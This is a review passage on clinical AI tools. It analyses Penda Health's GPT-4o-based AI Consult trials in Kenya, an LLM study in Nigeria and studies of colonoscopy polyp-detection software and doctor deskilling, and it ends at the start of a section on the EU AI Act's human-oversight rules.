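Penda Health, which runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has put a language model into ordinary visits, where it can affect patients' treatment, unlike in the experiments with written cases. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor, provide most of the care at these clinics. The model checks an officer's notes for mistakes during the visit, and the officer decides what to do.

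Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the case of a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The tool then displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time and rarely wrong.

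### Why the check comes after the officer's notes

The tool, AI Consult, works inside the patient's electronic record. Whenever an officer fills in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the record system sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. The officer must acknowledge a red pop-up alert before continuing, but can then leave the plan unchanged.

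*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda arrived at this design. An earlier version gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. The tool now checks each field as the officer leaves it, when the officer has formed an opinion but can still change it.

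Penda wanted the tool to interrupt only for serious problems, to avoid alert fatigue. In early tests, the model raised so many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories that Penda loosened that rule, though missing vital signs still triggered a red alert. Even so, at the start of the 2025 study, about 45% of visits had a red result the first time the model checked some part of the notes.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits from 2024 that used the tool's earlier, button-operated version. The physicians judged the advice actively harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and officers adopted at least part of it in 67 of those (58%). The advice reduced the risk in only 22% of the visits where the officer's first notes contained a safety problem.

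The two percentages aren't really comparable, so they don't show a preference for bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to benefit from good advice.

### Fewer errors after a campaign to use the tool

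Penda and OpenAI studied the current version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, then judged the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often the physicians found errors in the notes of officers who had the tool.

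| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% interval) | Reduction in main period (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report that one treatment error was avoided for about every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Officers using AI Consult still made many mistakes, at least in the physicians' judgment.

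In the first month, officers with the tool left red alerts unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as the other officers, whose alerts were generated but not shown to them. Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others, managers discussed cases where a red alert had helped, and each officer was told their own rate of unresolved red alerts and how they ranked among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

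Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for much of the improvement in care. It probably helped, but Penda was also making the tool faster and rewriting its instructions during the first month. Some officers may not have seen the early alerts. One infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the model raised several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

Officers with the tool also began to get fewer red results at the first check, before any alert appeared. The share of visits with a red result at that check fell from 45% to 35%, while it hardly changed in the other group. The officers may have been learning medicine or learning to write notes that the model accepts, and nobody tested which by taking the tool away.

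The physicians who judged the notes often disagreed. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was only 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement would tend to hide a benefit rather than create one. A more serious worry is that officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters against 490 by the end, so some of the other officers' apparent errors may have been steps they took but didn't write down. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff helped analyse it.

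### A trial that measured what happened to patients

The quality study found little difference in how patients felt. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group who answered a call were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later reported a larger test of outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published in *Nature Medicine* in June.

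The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Officers received no extra incentives to follow the advice. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. Treatment failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned moves to emergency or higher-level care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

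Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment, the odds of failure were instead lower with AI (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither difference is statistically significant. Press accounts have tended to report only one of these results. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives only the unadjusted percentages, while Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in failures.

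The two results can differ because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. The trial randomised officers, not patients, so each busy officer added hundreds of visits to one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the other, while at Pipeline 90 were in the AI group and 585 in the other.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
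|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because most of the AI group went to the clinic where failures are common. The trial's statistical model avoids this problem by comparing patients within clinics. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many patients and many failures doesn't dominate the result.

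The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still compatible with odds of failure from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker support than it would be if each clinic's estimate were independent.

### Why better notes may not change outcomes

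The same panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers with AI Consult had 74% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 71% higher odds for their treatment plan. This did not lead to clearly better outcomes, but most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does.

Suppose treatment fails for 20 of every 1,000 patients, and better treatment could have prevented 8 of those failures. If the tool prevents 13% of treatment errors, as in the quality study, it would prevent about one of the 8. A trial would need roughly 600,000 patients to reliably distinguish 19 failures per 1,000 from 20. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told NPR that about 139,000 would be enough to detect a meaningful difference.

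The trial's precision was limited mainly because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, and a tool that gives advice could hardly be expected to halve them. They partly blame a lower failure rate than they expected, but the rate in the group without AI was 2%, as they had planned for.

Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Some good decisions may look like failures at first. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may come back three days later, still coughing and annoyed. In the quality study, 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 7.9% of those who had received inappropriate ones.

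However, the specific decisions that the trial counted did not improve. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever, against 79% without it, and they were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Some of these groups were small, but the results give reason to suspect that the notes improved more than the care. Spending on antibiotics did fall, though, by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents that the model cost to run.

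### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated the advice, checked how far the officer had followed it and judged whether that decision was justified.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 130 | 234 | 130 | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 50 | 298 | 76 | 424 |
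| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Total | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's decision justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

The panel judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but considered only 28.4% of the officers' decisions justified. In more than two-thirds of the "unjustified" decisions (487 of 716), the officer had followed part of the advice. If an alert recommended a repeat temperature reading, a malaria test and a different antibiotic, an officer who did the first two could be in this group. The 28.4% therefore mainly reflects how seldom officers did everything that a good alert recommended.

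The outright overrides are harder to defend. Officers rejected 232 alerts outright, and the panel thought they were right in only 18 cases. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the good advice. But good advice was much more common, so they rejected 206 good alerts and 17 unsafe ones. Compared with carrying out every alert automatically, these overrides would be worth having only if following an unsafe alert did, on average, more than 12 times as much harm as ignoring a good one. That is possible, because a dangerous drug can do far more damage than a missing test, but the trial did not measure it.

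The officers had real authority over the final decision. They had seen the patient, had written their own plan first and could dismiss a red alert with a click. As with the sepsis alerts, the main failure was disuse rather than automation bias. Better advice from a newer model could do little to fix this, since most of the advice was already good.

Penda's campaign suggests that managers can get officers to respond to more alerts, but ranking officers by unresolved alerts also penalizes them for disagreeing. By the end of the quality study, the most compliant tenth of officers had left no red alerts unresolved. About 4% of the red alerts in the trial were unsafe or inappropriate, so zero unresolved alerts may not be a good target. A fairer measure would count only alerts that a reviewer had found correct, and would let officers record why they disagreed.

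### What reviewers can't see in the notes

An officer may have a good reason to override the tool but not record it. The pharmacy may have run out of the drug, or the patient may be unable to pay for the test. A panel that sees only the notes could easily judge such decisions too harshly. One Penda officer also complained that the tool gave red alerts for injected medicines even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything.

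*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers examined each patient, wrote a plan and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. For 59 patients, academic physicians also compared the plans using only the written records.

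The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. For the same 59 patients, the physicians who had met them found a drop of only 4 points, which could be due to chance. Across all 450 patients in this comparison, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments reduced this by about one point. The health workers followed a third of the model's recommendations. Of all its recommendations, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of the ones the workers followed, so the workers were only slightly better than chance at picking out the useful ones.

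Blood and urine tests gave a more objective check. After the model's comments, health workers ordered 24 more anaemia tests for patients whose results were known, and one of these was positive. In the World Bank's version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that such tools are "not yet a public health priority" in poorer countries.

The Nigerian results don't show that the Kenyan panel was wrong. The health workers had less responsibility than Penda's officers, because their plans never affected treatment. Also, 59 patients are too few to measure the gap between the two kinds of reviewer precisely. It is also unclear which reviewers were right. They seem to have disagreed mostly about patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model had recommended more treatment. The academics may have better understood the long-term danger, while the physicians in the clinic may have known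 that a patient who came about something else was unlikely to keep taking the tablets.

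## Colonoscopy without AI after months of working with it

Nobody tested how Penda's officers performed without AI Consult after they had used it. Researchers have studied this in colonoscopy, where many doctors use AI on some days and not on others. A Polish study published in August 2025 found that after clinics introduced AI, their experienced doctors detected fewer precancerous growths when they worked without it. A Japanese study and a Norwegian trial have since found no such decline.

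### How doctors find polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while watching the bowel wall on a screen. The doctor removes any polyps (small growths) and sends them to a laboratory. Some polyps are adenomas, which are benign but can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after a colonoscopy, or to die of it. However, the rate doesn't measure how many adenomas the doctor finds in each patient, so finding one of four counts the same as finding all four.

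*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas. Some never come into view. Others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them, and computer-aided detection (CADe) mainly helps with these. The software analyses the video as it plays, draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp and sometimes makes a sound. The doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

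Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with CADe and 36.7% without it. Studies of routine practice have often found smaller gains or none. At Stanford, for example, the rates were 40.1% with CADe and 41.8% without it. No randomised trial has yet shown that CADe reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), and many of the extra adenomas the software finds are tiny.

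### Nineteen doctors in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced CADe in late 2021. The centres' 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, they used the software for some patients but not others. The researchers compared the unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after.

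| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% (226 patients) |
| After AI arrived, without it | 648 | 22.4% (145 patients) |
| After AI arrived, with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). According to The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said they had not expected such a large and consistent drop. Romańczyk guessed that overreliance on AI was part of the reason, Fortune (2025) reports.

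The doctors may have been missing mostly small adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are larger or more abnormal, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy). The doctors found cancer in 6 patients in the first period and 8 in the second. These counts show no sign of a change in the detection of dangerous growths, but they are too small to rule one out.

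In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of artificial intelligence at Brunel University, commented that the paper shows AI still finds more cancers overall. However, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after the software was introduced (about 24%, counting colonoscopies with and without it) than before (28.4%).

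### Other explanations for the fall

How patients were assigned to AI or no AI could have distorted the result. Zhou says the trial at these centres assigned colonoscopies by date, but it isn't clear whether this applied to every unassisted patient in the second period. If staff had sent the patients most likely to have adenomas to the rooms with AI, doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the unassisted patients. But moving patients between the two groups can't lower the combined detection rate, which fell by more than four points. Allocation might explain part of the drop in unassisted detection, but something else must have changed too.

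The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall either. Women made up 62% of the unassisted group in the first period and 55% in the second. Men in the study had 78% higher odds of an adenoma, so doctors should have found slightly more adenomas in the second period. The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.73, so adjusting for the recorded differences made the fall look larger. Patients could still have differed in ways that nobody recorded.

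Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that workload might be the cause, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. A doctor with more procedures to do may withdraw the tube faster and see less, but the study did not report withdrawal times. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a study at a Montreal hospital, gives weak evidence against simple tiredness as the explanation. Without AI, doctors there found adenomas in 39.4% of patients in their first three procedures of the day and 40.9% in later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% in the first three to 39.9% in later ones. However, the comparison was between earlier and later procedures, so it does not show how having less time for each patient affects detection.

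A general change over time is harder to rule out, because the study had no comparison clinic that stayed without AI. If detection at such a clinic had fallen by four points over the same months, only two of the six points could be due to AI. The detection rate with AI also makes a general decline more plausible. It was 25.3%, but it should have been about 34% if the software had helped as much as it did in the pooled trials. A change in the patients or the working conditions would have lowered the rates both with and without AI, although the software may also have been of little use in these clinics.

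In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and colleagues describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. That seems right, because although chance probably doesn't explain the fall, we can't tell from the study how much of it AI caused.

### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the examination rooms had CADe software, and the doctors worked in rooms with and without it. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies with the software and 2,356 without, matched on patients' recorded characteristics.

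They tracked detection with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), a running total that shows whether someone is doing better or worse than an expected rate. In a simple version with an expected rate of 25%, each colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.25. The total rises by 5 for every 100 colonoscopies if a doctor finds adenomas in 30% of patients, and falls by 5 if the doctor finds them in 20%.

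Over the three years, doctors whose ADR was at least 25% before the software arrived got better at unassisted colonoscopies, while those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues conclude that unassisted detection did not decline, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal.

The study is reassuring about patients' results, but less so about the effect of AI. Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and this centre had no comparison group that never used the software. If practice alone would have improved their performance by five points and AI reduced it by two, the study would show a gain of three.

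Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a different problem in the Japanese data. Doctors found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas, which are close to becoming cancer, when they worked without AI. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This harm would occur while the AI is in use, so it could happen even if no doctor lost any skill.

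In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers confirm the differences between colonoscopy without AI and with it (4.6% against 3.0% for high-grade adenomas, 1.8% against 0.7% for invasive cancers), but warn that the numbers are small: 79 high-grade adenomas against 72, and 31 cancers against 16. But 79 is 3.4% of 2,356 patients, so the 4.6% may be a share of the adenomas found, not of the patients. If so, software that finds many extra small adenomas would lower the percentage without causing anyone to miss a dangerous one.

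That leaves the cancers, which chance alone would split this unevenly about 4% of the time. They averaged 20.6 mm across, a size that is hard to overlook with or without a box around the growth. The reply's explanation, that the two groups of patients differed in some unrecorded way, is therefore more convincing than distraction. It also means that the matching may have failed to make the groups alike.

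### Before, during and after AI in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics aimed to perform at least 100 colonoscopies without AI, then 100 with it, then 100 without it again. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

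The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, the same measure Norway's national quality registry uses. The doctor judges the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, so the measure doesn't require laboratory results. Unlike the ADR, it leaves out adenomas smaller than 5 mm and includes polyps that are not adenomas.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
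|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 216 of 678 (31.9%) | 257 of 651 (39.5%) | 173 of 476 (36.3%) |
| Experienced doctors | 304 of 1,075 (28.3%) | 291 of 1,088 (26.7%) | 284 of 1,045 (27.2%) |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, while the experienced ones did not. Neither group's detection rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill.

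The less experienced group seems to have kept more than half of its improvement mostly because each doctor's share of the colonoscopies changed. The three of its seven doctors who had found the fewest polyps at the start performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase. The combined rate of the other four hardly changed, going from 37.5% to 38.8%. When the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34). That ratio doesn't allow for differences between the patients, who were older in the last phase and less likely to have inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make a polyp more likely, so adjusting for them as well would probably have lowered the ratio.

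For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). At the lower end of that interval, detection would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, which is almost as large a drop as the Polish one. The trial found no deskilling, but it was too small to rule out a moderate amount.

### Do the results conflict?

The Polish and Norwegian results are both compatible with a modest loss, although they look contradictory. An odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%, lies within both confidence intervals.

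The studies also used different measures. A doctor who began to overlook 3 mm adenomas would have a lower ADR but the same score in the Norwegian registry. The Polish results fit this possibility, since detection of advanced adenomas stayed level while overall detection fell. If doctors miss only small adenomas, the loss matters less to patients than the fall in overall detection suggests.

Timing may also matter. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. In Norway, the experienced doctors' last phase came about four months after the phase with AI, on average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the software. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the suggestion doesn't come from a rival team. But the Japanese doctors also switched back and forth between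 AI and no AI, and their detection didn't decline. Timing can't explain why they differed from the Polish doctors, although three years of extra practice might.

### Less able or less attentive

A doctor may find fewer adenomas without AI because they can no longer recognise flat ones, or because they have stopped looking as carefully. The second is no better for the patient, but a reminder might fix it, whereas a doctor who has lost the ability needs retraining. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and thought the Polish doctors might just have changed their habits.

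Eye movements offer some evidence about this. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (Troya, Fitting and colleagues, 2022), 21 people with varying experience watched 29 colonoscopy videos with and without CADe while a device tracked their eyes. The software spotted polyps faster than people did, but people did not react any faster with its help. With CADe, their eyes also travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. In a letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov take this to mean that doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

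However, shorter eye movements do not necessarily mean a worse search. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked five experts during 158 real colonoscopies. When the experts found an adenoma, their eyes had on average moved less between measurements (29.9 pixels against 33.3) and had spent more time on the bottom edge of the screen. Both measures exclude time spent looking at the polyps themselves. Someone who examines each part of the bowel wall slowly may therefore have shorter eye movements than someone who glances around.

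Neither study tracked doctors who had got used to AI and then had to work without it. Together they make it plausible that software changes how people search, but they can't show that the change continues after the software is switched off.

A Japanese trial shows how much attention alone can matter. The American Gastroenterological Association's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate* describes how 18 doctors examined 400 patients, half of whom were randomly assigned to an examination with gaze feedback. A high tone sounded when the doctor looked towards the edges of the screen and a low one when they didn't. The doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients with feedback and 39.2% without it, in about the same time. The gain was concentrated among doctors who had rarely looked at the edges before.

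Detection in the Japanese trial rose by more than twice as much as it fell in Poland, although no one learned to recognise a new kind of polyp. A change in where doctors look could therefore be enough to explain the Polish result. Neither the Japanese gain nor the Polish fall extended to advanced adenomas.

### A trial that could tell them apart

In all three studies of deskilling, every doctor used AI, so none could compare them with colleagues who never had it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the missing comparison as the "skilling effect":

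skilling effect at time t = average result for doctors who had AI until t and then lost it − average result at t for doctors who never had it

A negative effect means that doctors lost skill after working with AI, and a positive one means that they learned from it. To measure this effect, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomly assigning some doctors to always have AI, some to never have it, and others to start or stop using it at different times. Because all the doctors are measured over the same period, a winter with fewer adenomas would affect every group alike.

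Most trials can't measure this effect, and it may distort some trials' estimates of AI's benefit. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 30% of patients if they have never used AI, 36% if they always use it, and 25% if they have become used to it and must work without it. A trial that randomly switches the software on and off for each patient would compare 36% with 25% and report a benefit of 11 points. A clinic that adopted AI for everyone would gain only 6 points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may have exaggerated the benefits of CADe in earlier trials. Zhou replies that the idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had already been exposed to AI.

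Even the skilling effect combines lost ability with reduced effort. To separate them, a trial could also use something that restores attention, such as the gaze tones, in half of the unassisted examinations. The table shows invented detection rates for each possibility.

| Examination without AI | Doctors who never used AI | Doctors who lost AI: less effort | Doctors who lost AI: less ability |
|---|---|---|---|
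| Ordinary | 30% | 24% | 24% |
| With gaze tones | 36% | 36% | 30% |

If the gap disappears when everyone has the tones, the doctors were still able to find adenomas. If it stays the same, they have probably lost some of that ability. A test on recorded videos would also help, because everyone would see the same images for the same length of time, regardless of how carefully they usually steer the camera.

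### Doctors who learn with AI from the start

Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors could lose. The best available comparison gives a surprisingly positive result. Orzeszko and colleagues followed six Polish doctors after training that included at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. Three had trained with CADe and three without it. They then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor performed without AI.

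The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for those who had not. They also found more sessile lesions, which are flat and easily missed (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They took about a minute longer to withdraw the tube, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors had learned to inspect the bowel more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts during training.

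If that is right, the software helped the trainees learn, which is the opposite of never-skilling. But the evidence is weaker than the figure of 6,000 patients suggests, because the comparison is between three doctors and three others, who were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training. Rates also vary widely between doctors, and those of the seven less experienced doctors in Norway ranged from 22% to 46% at the start. If the Polish trainees varied as much, a gap of five percentage points between two groups of three would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

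The Norwegian trial gives less reason to expect that doctors learn from AI. Its less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, but afterwards they did about as well without it as they had before. Their last phase came an average of 17 months after their first, and one might expect doctors at this stage to improve in that time, so AI could have held back some of their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors may have had little left to learn.

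Many more trials have tested trainees while the software was on. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* reviews such trials up to May 2026. Better results with AI help today's patients, but they don't show how the trainees would perform without it. The trainees in Orzeszko's study also had human supervisors, so even that study provides little evidence about trainees who learn mainly from the software.

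### Practising without AI

In a 2026 survey, 77% of US physicians were worried about losing skills, but this doesn't show that skill loss is common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only the Polish study as direct evidence of how doctors perform without AI after they have used it. The review missed or excluded the Japanese and Norwegian studies, but even with those, there is little evidence for such a widespread concern.

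The usual proposal is regular practice without AI, similar to the AI-off assessments that Vaishya and Vaish want for surgeons. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the system disabled. However, the Polish doctors were already working without AI in 47% of their colonoscopies when their detection fell. If AI caused that fall, frequent practice without it was not enough to prevent it. The problem might be that the practice came without feedback, since doctors who don't know they have become less attentive can keep repeating the same poor search.

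If AI works, practicing without it on real patients would also mean missing more adenomas. Based on the pooled trials, about 8 more patients in every 100 would leave with no adenoma found. Simulation avoids this, though someone would need to check that skill on a simulator carries over to the clinic.

Another proposal is for doctors to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. This is easy with a mammogram, which a radiologist can read for as long as necessary. It is harder in a colonoscopy, because the software usually draws a box around a polyp before the doctor has noticed it, and the camera soon moves on. A manufacturer could delay the box by a few seconds for trainees, or show them the polyps they missed only after they have inspected a section of the bowel. Either would let trainees search for themselves first. The idea is reasonable, but the studies described here didn't test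 whether it preserves skill.

van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. This is probably the most useful recommendation, because a combined rate can rise while unassisted detection falls. But it would work much better for a department than for an individual. The 19 Polish doctors performed an average of 34 unassisted colonoscopies each in three months. Even with 100, a doctor whose true rate was 28% would often score anywhere from 19% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies before and 820 after, and more if results vary between doctors.

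An announced audit shows what doctors can do when they are trying, while routine records show what they usually do. If doctors do well in the audit but poorly in the routine records, the hospital has a problem with attention, and gaze feedback or shorter procedure lists might help more than a training course.

### Skills that might safely lapse

van de Sande and colleagues object to treating every decline as harmful. When software reliably takes over part of a task, they write, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to others. A doctor who relies on the boxes to spot polyps might become better at exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths to remove. They call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot.

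The argument has some force. If AI raises detection by g points when it is on and lowers it by l points when it is off, and a share u of colonoscopies take place without it, the average change is:

(1 − u) × g − u × l

If the gain with AI is 8 points and the loss without it is 6, patients are better off on average as long as fewer than 57% of colonoscopies are done without AI. If the software were unavailable only 5% of the time, the average gain would be 7.3 points. A hospital in that position could reasonably accept some deskilling rather than withhold AI from patients to give doctors practice.

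But the calculation depends on AI improving detection, which it doesn't always do in routine use. At the Polish centres, detection with AI was lower than it had been before they introduced the software, so there was no visible benefit to offset the loss. The centres would need to establish that AI helped before accepting any decline in detection without it.

An average also doesn't show what happens when the software fails. Catherine Menon of the University of Hertfordshire warned that a cyberattack could leave doctors without AI and worse at the job than before they had it. They would at least know the AI was gone, and could postpone some examinations or work more slowly. But if the software is running and misses a flat growth, the doctor gets no sign that anything is wrong.

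People can let their long division lapse because calculators almost never get it wrong, but a doctor with the final decision in a colonoscopy is supposed to find what the software misses. That takes the same searching skill that the software's boxes make less necessary. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that hospitals must preserve the abilities doctors need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". For polyp detection, those abilities make up most of the skill, at least until the software misses so little that a second search by the doctor is no longer worthwhile. Some people who want AI to make decisions without a doctor instead cite deskilling as a reason to stop relying on the doctor's check at all.

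Other skills in the same examination may be safer to give up. If software measured polyps more accurately than doctors, doctors could stop estimating sizes by eye, because they would notice an absurd measurement and could still check it with an instrument. A hospital deciding which skills to maintain could start by asking how a doctor would find out that the software was wrong. If the only way is to do the task again without the software, the doctor needs to stay good at the task.

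## Laws that rely on the doctor as the safeguard

The European Union requires companies to build high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them. The United States exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. Both rules rely on clinicians to check the AI's advice, but doctors often accepted wrong advice in the experiments with planted errors.

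*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in the *BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid gland by ultrasound and sees a nodule, or lump, that looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a biopsy, and perhaps further treatment, that they didn't need. If the doctor overrides it and the nodule is cancer, treatment starts late and the patient may sue.

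### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that is covered by certain other EU laws and must be assessed by an outside body before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation is one of those laws, and most diagnostic software needs this outside assessment, so the thyroid tool would almost certainly count as high-risk.

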